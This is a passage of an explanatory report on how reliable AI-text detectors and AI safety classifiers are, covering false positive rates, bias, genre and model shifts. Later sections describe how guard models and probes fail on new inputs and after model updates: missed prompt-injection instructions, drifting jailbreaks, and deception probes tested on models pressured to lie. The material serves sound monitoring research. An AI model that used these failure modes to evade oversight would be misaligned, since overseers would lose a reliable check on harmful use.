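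The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends on how many such writers exist. Garland acknowledges that their share and the distance are unknown, and chose the example's figures to reproduce the false positive rates of 10% to 20% in earlier studies. The example is therefore not independent evidence that false positive rates must be so high.

A distance of 0.05 is also a very demanding condition. Even a detector with a perfect model of the student's style would be wrong 47.5% of the time on an even mix of that student's essays and AI essays. Prose can be fairly predictable and still be much farther than this from AI text. At a distance of 0.5, the bound in Garland's example drops to 3%, and at 0.8 or more it disappears.

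One of Garland's two reasons for thinking the figures plausible is a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. But a poor detector can flag writing that a better one would easily identify as human. According to Schnell, the average rate fell to 11.6% when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, so these detectors were largely responding to plain wording. Garland warns elsewhere in the paper that a classifier's failure doesn't prove that two sources are close.

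The other reason is an estimated distance of 0.2 to 0.4 between human writing as a whole and passages from GPT-3 models. Garland takes this as an upper limit for the students whose writing is most like AI's, and infers that distances below 0.1 are plausible. But according to the paper's appendix, the distance for a pooled group can't exceed the average distance of its members. Suppose half of all students write only in style X, half write only in style Y, and AI uses each style half the time. The pooled distance is then 0, even though every student's distance from AI is 0.5.

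### What false positive rates near zero imply

Rearranging the bound turns measured error rates into a limit on the number of AI-like writers:

share of AI-like writers ≤ FPR / (TPR − d)

In Epoch AI's test, Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages and caught at least 99% of the AI passages written from a plain prompt. If 10% of the human passages had come from writers within 0.05 of that AI text, Pangram would have been expected to flag about 47 of them. Zero flags are compatible with an FPR of up to 0.6%, so at most about 0.6% of the passages could have come from such writers. Published authors may be less like AI than students are, but the results were similar for admissions essays written before ChatGPT. Pangram wrongly labeled at most 0.1% of those essays "AI". Even if it gave that label to only half of AI-written admissions essays, at most about 0.2% of the applicants' essays could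 have come from writers that close to AI.

Garland's 10% is therefore far too high for these populations, at least for this AI text. The limit can't be applied to other populations, such as students summarising the same article in 500 words, a task that Garland expects to make human and AI writing more alike. Schnell cites a study by Jiang and colleagues in which detectors separated human and AI essays for the Graduate Record Examination almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native writers, but those detectors were built for that one exam.

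A low false positive rate limits the share of human writers whose text resembles AI text only if the detector's true positive rate is high on the same kind of text. For example, if a detector catches 6% of AI essays and wrongly flags 0.1% of human ones, up to a tenth of the human writers could still each produce essays with a distribution within 0.05 of the AI's in total variation distance.

A detector with an FPR near zero may still falsely flag a few people constantly. An average FPR of 0.1% could mean that every student faces a one-in-a-thousand risk on each essay, or that one student in a thousand is falsely flagged on every essay. In the second case, the same ten students at a university of 10,000 would face accusations all year. Testing several essays by each writer would distinguish the two cases.

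A university can avoid estimating distances by following Garland's advice to collect essays known to be human-written from each group of students and each type of task, run the detector on them and count the false flags. If the detector flags none of 300 essays from one group on one type of task, the university can be 95% confident that the FPR for that group and task is below about 1%.

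## How AI-text detectors perform across genres, writers and models

Researchers also use the method Garland advises, collecting human-written texts of a new kind and counting the false flags, to test detectors on texts unlike those their makers tuned them on. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the average of 61% false flags mentioned in the previous section, which was for essays non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL, an English exam. The same seven detectors falsely flagged an average of only 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, whose wording was unusually predictable. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the eighth-graders' essays, the average flag rate rose to 57%, although not all of those flags were clearly wrong, since ChatGPT had edited the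 essays. Liang and colleagues note that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, an old language model.

Jiang and colleagues' detectors, built for Graduate Record Examination essays, showed no such bias, although Schnell reports that these detectors also used perplexity as one of their signals. Schnell sees no contradiction, because Liang's group tested general-purpose tools. Predictability may therefore be a fair signal when the developer knows how predictable the writers being tested normally are.

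Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, tested 12 detectors on eight genres of text and 11 language models. Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, reprint the open detectors' false positive rates at a threshold of 0.5, the obvious choice for a score between 0 and 1. GLTR flagged 99.3% of the human texts, LLMDet 96%, Fast-DetectGPT 23.2% and Binoculars none. Dugan and colleagues advise setting an open trained classifier's threshold on human writing from the intended domain before using it. Even when thresholds were set to allow a 5% false positive rate, detection varied widely. RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphrasing model, caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but 0.4% of its film reviews.

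### Fiction, blogs and science

Epoch AI's test in June 2026 used newer language models and commercial detectors. Its 495 human passages, each about 500 words long, came from 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by an author and wrote a new one in the same style. For comparison, each model also wrote about the same topics from short prompts with no author to imitate.

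The detectors caught nearly all the plainly prompted text in every genre. Their errors on the other passages depended heavily on genre.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human fiction flagged | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Human blogs flagged | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Human scientific writing flagged | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Imitated fiction missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitated blogs missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
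| Imitated scientific writing missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |
| All imitations missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |

Originality.ai seems to give higher scores to fiction, so a fixed threshold catches more AI-written stories but also wrongly flags more human-written ones. It flagged 95% of AI imitations of fiction and 9.7% of human-written fiction, a likelihood ratio of about 10. On scientific writing, it misses far more AI imitations, but a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 117. If 10% of the passages in each genre were AI imitations, a flagged story would have a 52% chance of being AI-written, and a flagged scientific passage a 93% chance. The scientific figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single false flag. The fiction figure is also uncertain because each author supplied five passages, so the 16 false flags could have come from as few as four writers.

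Miss rates also varied with the model that wrote the text. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations but only 5% of those by each of the other two models. Originality.ai's highest miss rate was 27%, on imitations by GPT-5.5. Pangram did worst on Gemini's imitations of scientists, missing 16 of 33 passages, while GPTZero missed 12 of the same 33.

Some of these misses were "mixed" verdicts, which Epoch AI did not count as flags because AI had written the whole passage. Counting them as flags would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations to 6.1%. GPTZero's would fall less, from 10.8% to 8.8%, and Originality.ai never returns a mixed verdict. Counting mixed verdicts as flags adds no false flags on these human passages, but it multiplied false flags in the admissions-essay study.

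### Thirteen detectors on the same manuscripts

The authors in Epoch AI's test were established writers, so its test provides little evidence about the second-language writers in Liang's study. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) studied 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, taken from a professional editing service's records from 2018 to 2025. Each manuscript was available in its original form and as revised by a native-speaking editor. Park and colleagues ran 13 open detectors on them with their standard settings and counted every flag on a manuscript from 2018 to 2022 as a false positive.

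On the unedited manuscripts from those years, Binoculars had a false positive rate of 0.0%, and three other detectors had rates below 1%. Four detectors based on simple word-probability statistics wrongly flagged between 99.8% and 100% of the manuscripts. The remaining detectors had false positive rates from 17% to 93%.

Comparing these rates with results on other human text helps show what caused them. The middle columns below come from RAID and from *IdeaLens*, which ran many detectors on 19 varied collections of human writing.

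| Detector | RAID, threshold of 0.5 | 19 collections, detector's own threshold | Non-native manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 23.2% | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| RADAR | 3.5% | 17.4% | 88.3% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors | 2.9–6.6% | 3.5–4.4% | 93.1% |
| GLTR | 99.3% | not tested this way | 99.9% |

GLTR flags almost everybody at this kind of threshold, so its result has little to do with non-native writers. Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flags about a quarter of human texts in all three tests, which is consistent but unacceptable. RADAR and OpenAI's detectors did far worse on the non-native manuscripts than elsewhere. The cause could be bias against the writers, the academic prose, or differences in how the researchers set up the tools. Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison.

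The professionally edited versions keep the author and the content the same. If plain second-language wording were the main cause of false flags, editing should reduce them. Human editing lowered the FPR of the classifier MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6% and that of another detector, LastDE+, from 19.9% to 27.3%. A claim that "AI detectors" are biased against unpolished English therefore needs to name the detector.

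Binoculars has a low false positive rate, but at its own threshold it detected only 40% of the AI-written texts in *IdeaLens*, so the low rate alone is not enough to recommend it.

Li and Wan tested whether detectors' accuracy differed between groups of learners, using 5,138 essays by students across Asia and versions written by 12 language models posing as those students. The accuracy of nearly every open detector varied with the students' level of English and with whether they used English as a native, second or foreign language. This is limited evidence of unfair accusations, because accuracy was calculated over human and AI texts together, and AI wrote 92% of them. Much of the variation could come from differences in how often detectors missed the models' imitations of different students. Only 73 of the 2,569 students were native speakers.

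*IdeaLens* provides more direct evidence. It includes 3,909 essays by English learners, and the commercial detector Pangram 4 flagged at most one. These essays differ from Liang's 91 TOEFL essays, so the result does not show that Pangram would have classified those correctly, but it rules out a false positive rate near 61% for learners like those in *IdeaLens*.

### A threshold carried to new kinds of text

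*IdeaLens* also tests whether a detector's false positive rate (FPR) stays within its limit on texts other than those used to set the threshold. The paper introduces two detectors trained on the same million web documents. ProseLens is given the whole text, while the other detector, also called IdeaLens, is given only an outline of the text's ideas because it is meant to judge whether AI supplied them. Both detectors' thresholds are set to allow an FPR of 1% on 80,000 human-written web documents, divided equally among eight formats such as news, personal blogs and academic writing.

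On the 19 other collections, the average FPR was 0.6% for IdeaLens and 0.7% for ProseLens, so both detectors stayed within the 1% limit on average. But nearly all of ProseLens's false flags came from two collections. It flagged 11.3% of the human texts in a mixture of academic, news, fiction and web writing, and 2.2% of experts' reviews of research proposals. If a university's essays resembled the mixture, its FPR would be more than ten times the 1% it had planned for.

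Most of the false positives in that mixture were short texts. ProseLens, which was trained only on documents of at least 500 words, flagged 13.6% of the shorter human texts and 0.3% of the longer ones. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because ProseLens flagged almost none of the 3,493 short human texts in another collection.

A single threshold for all formats may be too strict for some and too loose for others, so the researchers also set one for each format. On three collections of peer reviews, this raised IdeaLens's detection rate by 12 to 14 percentage points, for example from 71.4% to 85.7%, while the FPR stayed below 1%. However, the FPR rose from 2.6% to 12.1% on the experts' reviews of research proposals, and from 0.4% to 2.2% on the essays by English learners. The researchers set the format thresholds using web documents, and a web format apparently covers too many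 kinds of writing for one threshold to guarantee an error rate on all of them. A university would do better to set its threshold using its own students' essays than using "academic writing" in general.

A detector's false positive rate stays close to its target when new texts come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set thresholds for nine open detectors on half of the human texts in each of two collections, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. On the other half, the average rates were 1.1% and 0.9%. Shortening the texts to 50 words affected the detectors differently. RADAR flagged 61% of the shortened human texts. Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate stayed at 1%, but its true positive rate fell from 72% to 32%. Binoculars' results barely changed. A teacher who runs short exam answers through a detector therefore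 needs to know which of its error rates depends on length.

### Unfamiliar AI text

The largest failures in *IdeaLens* are in catching AI text. For five of its collections, the table gives the share of human texts flagged as AI, followed by the share of AI texts caught. EditLens is another open detector, and its threshold was set on the same 80,000 documents. Pangram 4 uses its own published threshold.

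| Texts | Pangram 4 | ProseLens | EditLens | IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0.1%, 99.4% |
| Short stories | 0%, 100% | 0%, 99.8% | 0%, 21.6% | 0.1%, 97.0% |
| Peer reviews | 0%, 75.7% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 65.2% | 0.2%, 71.4% |
| Academic, news, fiction and web text | 3.3%, 99.7% | 11.3%, 100% | 1.0%, 92.9% | 4.8%, 87.3% |
| Web pages in 24 languages | 0%, 85.4% | 0%, 82.5% | 0%, 15.4% | 0.1%, 95.3% |

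EditLens has a very low false positive rate on short stories, but it misses nearly four in five of the AI-written ones. Testing it only on student essays would not have revealed this. Detection rates can also vary widely within a genre. Pangram 4 caught 75.7% of the AI-written peer reviews in this collection, but between 94.7% and 98.5% in three others.

The average for 24 languages is misleading because detection rates vary so much by language. Pangram 4 caught all of the pages written by Gemini 3.7 Flash in German and Spanish, but 69% in Tamil, 3.2% in Yoruba, 0.4% in Sinhala and none in Amharic. It flagged no human pages in any of these languages. A clean result in Amharic is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the page, because AI pages get the same result. In the Kazakh test described at the start of the report, an open detector made the opposite error and flagged most of the human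 text.

IdeaLens caught 96% of the AI pages in Amharic and 97.2% in Sinhala because a language model first writes an English outline of each page. When Gemini translated a sample of the AI pages into English, Pangram 4's detection rate rose from 78.5% to 100%. But translation also replaces the author's words with AI-written ones, and Pangram flagged 2.2% of the human pages after translation, compared with none before.

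New language models can also lower the TPR. IdeaLens caught 97% of stories by older models but only 51% to 79% of stories by each of four models released after its training data ended. ProseLens also did worse on two of the four. Pangram 4 did not, which suggests that a good detector doesn't have to fail as soon as a new model appears. For open detectors, which model wrote the text can matter more than deliberate evasion. For eight of the nine detectors that Shill and Nandi tested, the choice of model changed performance more than any of the 11 alterations they applied to the text.

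### Claims that detectors work and that they do not

There is real evidence both that detectors work and that they don't, but it comes from different detectors and different texts. The evidence against them includes the results for Liang's essays, RAID, and most of the open tools on Park's manuscripts. Dugan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that detectors were not robust enough for high-stakes use, and opposed using them to discipline anyone. The evidence in their favor includes the results for human passages in Epoch AI's test and the low error rates of the best commercial tools in Jabarian and Imas's audit.

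The risk of a false accusation depends most on the choice of detector. With the same manuscripts, a writer could face almost no risk of accusation from Binoculars and near-certain accusation from GLTR. An average across such different tools doesn't describe any of them, and a good result for one isn't evidence that another is reliable. Rankings can also change. Originality.ai had the highest overall detection rate in RAID, at 85% with a 5% false positive rate, but in Epoch AI's test two years later it had more false positives and missed more imitations than Pangram or GPTZero. The tests used different texts and detector versions, so a buyer needs recent results for the version on sale.

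The low FPR of the best commercial detectors has held across many kinds of human prose. Pangram flagged none of Epoch AI's passages, almost none of the essays by English learners and at most 0.1% of the pre-ChatGPT admissions essays as "AI". The admissions essays are especially good evidence because they were private. Dugan and colleagues warned that developers would tailor their detectors to public test sets, which would inflate results on those sets.

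Pangram 4 had a higher FPR on human prose based on AI ideas. *IdeaLens* had 17 computer scientists write 50 stories from outlines of AI-written stories, without seeing the originals. Pangram 4 flagged four of the 50, but none of the 1,345 ordinary human stories in another collection. The researchers suspect it was reacting to names common in AI fiction, such as Mara and Bellweather, which the writers had taken from the outlines. Four stories are too few for a precise rate, but a student who brainstorms with a chatbot and then writes alone may face a higher risk of being falsely flagged than tests on older human writing suggest.

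A high TPR has carried over much less well. In Epoch AI's test, TPR was nearly perfect for plainly prompted English text but fell when the models imitated scientists. Pangram 4's TPR fell to zero in Amharic. For a university worried about false accusations, a drop in TPR is less harmful than a rise in FPR. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 0.1%, and 10% of essays are AI-written. A flagged essay is then 99.1% likely to be AI-written. If the TPR drops to 52%, as Pangram's did on Gemini's imitations of scientists, that probability is still 98.3%. If the FPR instead rises to 10%, as Originality.ai's did on fiction, the probability falls to 52%.

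A drop in the TPR reduces the reliability of clean results more than that of flags. In the same example, an unflagged essay has about a 0.1% chance of being AI-written when the TPR is 99%, but a 5% chance when it is 52%. A conference that screens scientific papers can therefore have good reason to investigate the ones Pangram flags, but it can't certify the others as human-written. If a fifth of its papers were AI imitations like those in Epoch AI's test, about 6% of the papers that Pangram passed would be AI-written, or 11% if Gemini had written all the imitations. Pangram falsely flagged none of 165 scientific passages, which is compatible with an FPR of up to 1.8%. Even at that rate, a flagged paper would have about a 91% chance of being AI-written. That is high enough to justify asking the authors for drafts, but below the 99% that the university described earlier requires before it disciplines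 anyone.

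## Whether safety classifiers stay reliable on new inputs and updated models

The inputs to safety classifiers also change as people find new ways to misuse AI systems and companies give those systems new tasks. If the classifier is a probe, the company may also update the language model whose activations it reads.

New inputs or an updated model can disrupt a classifier's ranking, so that harmful inputs no longer score above harmless ones. They can also shift the scores without changing the ranking, which changes the error rates at the operator's chosen threshold.

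### The ranking and the threshold

In a hypothetical example, a probe scores five harmless requests and four harmful ones and flags any score of 7 or more. An update to the model then either raises every score by 3 or lowers every score by 3.

| | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5, 7, 8, 9 | 0% | 75% | 0.95 |
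| 3 added | 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 8, 10, 11, 12 | 40% | 100% | 0.95 |
| 3 subtracted | −2, −1, 0, 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |

The harmful request scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairings of a harmful request with a harmless one, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. Adding a constant to every score changes none of these comparisons, so the AUROC stays the same even though the FPR rises from 0% to 40%. Subtracting 3 from every score makes the probe miss every harmful request, and the operator sees no false alarms that would reveal the problem.

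Moving the threshold to 10 in the second row, or to 4 in the third, restores every original verdict. If an update instead mixed harmful and harmless scores, no threshold could separate them, and the operator would need a new probe. That usually takes more work, because training a probe requires labelled examples of both kinds, while setting a threshold for a chosen FPR requires only harmless ones.

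### Unfamiliar kinds of harm

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, on 60 hand-picked actions by AI agents, some of which broke a rule on, for example, privacy or payments. The model flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted actions. Ray also tested it on instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. It flagged 54% of the 35 planted instructions and 10% of the 97 genuine user tasks.

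The miss rate tripled from 15% to 46% while the false positive rate (FPR) hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would not have noticed the change. The likelihood ratio of a flag fell from about 9 to 5. A looser threshold would not solve the problem, because catching more of the planted instructions would push the FPR above 10%. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 54% detection rate runs from about 38% to 70%.

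General-purpose language models also ranked the AgentDojo instructions by risk less accurately than the hand-picked actions. When Ray asked them to rate risk from 0 to 100, the largest Qwen2.5 model tested had an AUROC of 0.998 on the hand-picked actions but about 0.81 on AgentDojo.

Ray attributes Llama Guard's misses to its categories of harmful content, which only partly cover violations of an agent's rules. A planted instruction to send a payment can look like any other payment request, but it is wrong because the user didn't give it. In a separate test, Ray made 123 pairs of examples with the same action and instruction, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from outside data. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs, while one with 3 billion did so in 15 and scored both versions equally in the rest. Llama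 Guard saw the AgentDojo instructions without any indication of their source, so some of its misses may have been unavoidable.

### A fixed detector over ten months

Inputs can also drift gradually while the target stays the same. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Huang and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless chatbot queries dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the following nine. At an FPR of 0.1%, the detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

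The detector missed more jailbreaks even with the false positive rate held constant, so its ranking of inputs had worsened. Retraining every week solved the problem. In the last month, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks at the same false positive rate.

Piet and colleagues retrained the detector without new human labels. Each week the current version labelled the new inputs, and they trained the next version on those labels. Over the whole period this worked as well as training on the true labels, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the current version to recognise most of the new ones.

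Self-labelling worked less well when the first detector was weaker. Starting with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 1%, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector that was never retrained. A detector with the same start that was retrained on true labels caught 99.8%. Piet and colleagues also warn that self-labelling would do poorly if a completely new jailbreak technique appeared, since the detector would label the new jailbreaks harmless and then train on those wrong labels.

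The dataset partly simulates how jailbreaks spread. About 3,000 of its jailbreaks are random draws from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked, weighted toward popular and rising templates. The dataset covers only templates that work with many harmful requests, and attackers who design a jailbreak for a single purpose may change their methods faster.

### One probe for many kinds of deception

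Developers often train a deception probe on pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contain the same factual statement, but one begins with an instruction to be honest and the other with an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell from the language model's activations which instruction the model received. Developers hope it will then recognise deception in situations very different from these simple examples.

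In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes, mainly to see which training choices matter most. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, the wording of the two instructions explained 71% of the variation in AUROC. The choice of facts, the layer of the model and the words the probe read each explained less than 3%.

They then wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. A probe with generic instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using a small validation set, reached 0.721. Using the best specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

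The largest gain came on questions about known facts in MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The generic probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe for lying under pressure reached 0.697. In one example, the model had to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, but it truthfully answered a question about faulty software. The generic probe flagged this answer, while a probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may respond to honesty that conflicts with the model's assigned role.

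The patterns that probes learned from other data transferred badly, but the activations may still contain the relevant information. Probes trained directly on examples from each dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, although they may have learned quirks of the dataset as well as signs of deception.

These results are evidence against relying on one general probe, but they overstate the benefit of specific ones. Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, and the best of 16 will look good partly by luck. When they picked the best probe using half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each kind of deception, so they knew in advance which probe matched it. The matching probe beat the generic probe in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among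 the top three in only 8.

There is also some evidence that different kinds of deception share a signal. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other kinds of deception had correlations of at least 0.84 with one another, so a few probes might cover many kinds.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and use probes that match, possibly several at once. But every extra probe can add false alarms. If 16 probes each had an FPR of 1% and erred independently, about 15% of honest answers would trigger at least one of them. An AUROC of 0.697 is low for a monitor, and the researchers did not test whether any probe's FPR stays stable when its threshold is fixed.

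### A new model beneath an old probe

After a model is updated, a probe that reads its activations can still rank prompts well even though the probe's old threshold no longer works. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts from a model's activations and set each threshold to give a false positive rate of 1%. They then replaced the model with its successor, kept the old probe and threshold, and scored the same prompts again. They made 18 comparisons using 16 updates to public models with up to 9 billion parameters.

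In the first phase, the FPR at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons, most of which were between a base model and the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. The second phase had nine updates, mostly to models that could already follow instructions. The FPR at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 comparisons.

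| Update | FPR after, as a multiple of before | TPR before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-following | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first stage of later training | 5.9 | 71%, 90% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base models | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last stage of training | 1.1 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
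| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple of 17.4 is an average over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so it differs from the ratio of these two rates.) The probe also caught twice as many harmful prompts, but the LR of a flag fell from 39 to 5. If 1% of prompts were harmful, 28% of flags would have been right before the update and only 5% after it.

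The change in the last row is more dangerous because the operator would see fewer false alarms even though the share of harmful prompts that the probe missed rose from 26% to 64%. A flag also became stronger evidence that a prompt was harmful.

Shire and Kim gave the models plain prompts in the first phase but mostly used each model's own chat format in the second. Because the phases differ in more than the kind of update, the higher damage count in the first doesn't show that training a model to follow instructions is the most harmful kind. The chat format also changed in three of the second-phase updates, including both that doubled the FPR.

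In a controlled experiment, Shire and Kim briefly trained copies of Mistral 7B on either general instructions or examples meant to make the model safer. After 25 training steps, the FPR at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times its target with the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The safety training appears to have moved harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run, but the difference suggests that companies should be especially careful to recheck their probes after safety training.

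### Checking and re-setting the threshold

Shire and Kim's check requires the harmless prompts that the operator used to set the threshold. The operator runs them through the updated model, scores them with the old probe, and compares the mean and spread of the new scores with those of the old ones. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the mean and spread are enough to estimate the share of each set above the threshold, which is the FPR. The check raises an alarm if the estimated FPR has at least doubled or halved.

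Suppose the old scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives an FPR of 1%. If the update raises the mean to 0.5, the FPR becomes 3.4%. If it also raises the standard deviation to 1.2, the FPR becomes 6.4%. Such changes have a larger relative effect when the FPR is low. The same shift in the mean multiplies an FPR of 1% by 3.4 but an FPR of 5% by only 2.5. In the actual comparisons, the FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases when the target was 1% and in 5 of 18 when the target was 5%.

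The spread of the harmless scores also matters in real updates. Shire and Kim tested how well changes in these scores explained the change in FPR across 63 second-phase comparisons at different layers. Estimates using both the mean and the spread were within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 90% of comparisons, compared with 73% for estimates using the mean alone.

They tested the check itself on 156 first-phase comparisons, again at different layers. The table also includes three alternatives, the last of which tests for any difference between the old and new scores.

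| Check | Damaging changes caught | Other changes correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or below 0.70 | 2% | 100% |
| Mean and spread of harmless scores | 92% | 90% |
| Count of harmless prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| General test for a difference in scores | 97% | 54% |

Counting how many stored prompts the probe now flags works about as well as the bell-curve estimate and is easier to explain. The general test is too sensitive, since scores can change without affecting the false positive rate much.

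The repair uses the same prompts. The operator sets the new threshold at the score that 1% of them reach under the updated model. In all nine first-phase comparisons, this brought the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A single repair is less precise than this average. With 1,000 prompts, the new threshold depends on the tenth-highest score, so the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

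Resetting the threshold does not always restore the old TPR. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, down from 40% before the update. In most of the other first-phase comparisons, the TPR was close to its old value or higher.

The stored prompts must also resemble the harmless prompts that users send. After Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was updated to Phi-3.5-mini, the false positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts was only 1.2 times its old value, so an operator checking only those prompts would have seen no reason to act. But the probe flagged 2.2 times as many prompts from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. An operator whose users often ask such questions should keep a separate set of them to check the probe.

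### Noticing a shift without labels

Re-scoring a fixed set of stored prompts can show whether the model has changed, but not whether users' inputs have changed. To detect new inputs, an operator has to monitor live traffic, where requests arrive without labels.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor that compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with an equally large sample from the start. For each possible score, the monitor finds the share of each sample at or below that score and raises an alarm if the largest gap between the shares is too big. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as reworded harmful requests or real jailbreaks. Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of new input.

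The monitor detected the shift in 694 of the 800 tests, or 87%. It raised an alarm in all 800, but Leong did not count an alarm as a detection if it came before the shift or if a matching stream without a shift also set one off. With the smaller window, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

On 500-prompt streams without a shift, the monitor raised a false alarm 2.0% of the time for the Text-Moderation classifier, 3.0% for Llama Guard 3, 8.0% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for a classifier based on DeBERTa. At these rates, a service that handled a million requests a day and restarted the monitor every 500 requests would get between 40 and 190 false alarms a day.

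A classifier can raise more false alarms when harmless traffic is varied. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including conversations, computer code and creative writing, the DeBERTa classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. An operator should therefore set the alarm threshold using the full range of its normal traffic.

An alarm shows that the scores have changed, which doesn't necessarily mean the classifier has become less accurate. Most of the new prompts in Leong's tests were harmful, so a classifier that correctly gave them high scores would also set off the monitor. In that case, the base rate would have changed while the TPR and FPR stayed the same.

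A classifier can also become less accurate without setting off the monitor. If new jailbreaks score as low as harmless prompts, the classifier misses them and the overall distribution of scores hardly changes. Even new prompts that score differently must be common enough for the monitor to detect. In Leong's simulations, the monitor detected at least 80% of shifts only once the new prompts made up about 20% of traffic. Another method, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took around 930 prompts. If one in 1,000 requests is harmful, a change in how people write harmful requests would affect at most 0.1% of traffic, far below either level.

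Piet and colleagues propose a way to find missed jailbreaks directly. Their system looks for requests that got a harmful response and replaces the harmful question with ten others that the model would normally refuse. If the new responses contain at least five different kinds of harm, the rest of the prompt is probably a jailbreak. At an FPR of 1%, this caught 96% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses. It also caught three quarters of those that the retrained detector had missed. The method relies on another classifier to recognise harmful responses, so that classifier's mistakes can affect its results.

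### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

Some companies promise customers that no employee will read their prompts, so they can't check a guard model's verdicts by hand. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, trained other models to predict whether a verdict is correct, given the prompt and the verdict. They used 13 labelled datasets and three guard models. For each test, they trained a predictor on 12 of the datasets and applied it to the remaining one, which stood in for unfamiliar traffic.

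The best results came from giving GPT-5.4 written instructions and ten labelled examples. It correctly judged whether the guard model Granite Guardian's verdict was right 84% of the time. Assuming the verdict was always right would have been correct 58% of the time, which was Granite Guardian's average accuracy. But there are only two possible verdicts, so deciding that one is wrong means choosing the other. GPT-5.4 was therefore in effect a second, more accurate guard model, and its own accuracy could also fall on new inputs.

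These predictions from GPT-5.4 were yes-or-no, but the other predictors also gave probabilities. On the unseen datasets, their average AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones ranged from 0.55 to 0.78, so most were useful for ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be right. The probabilities themselves were much less reliable, and even the best predictor had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206.

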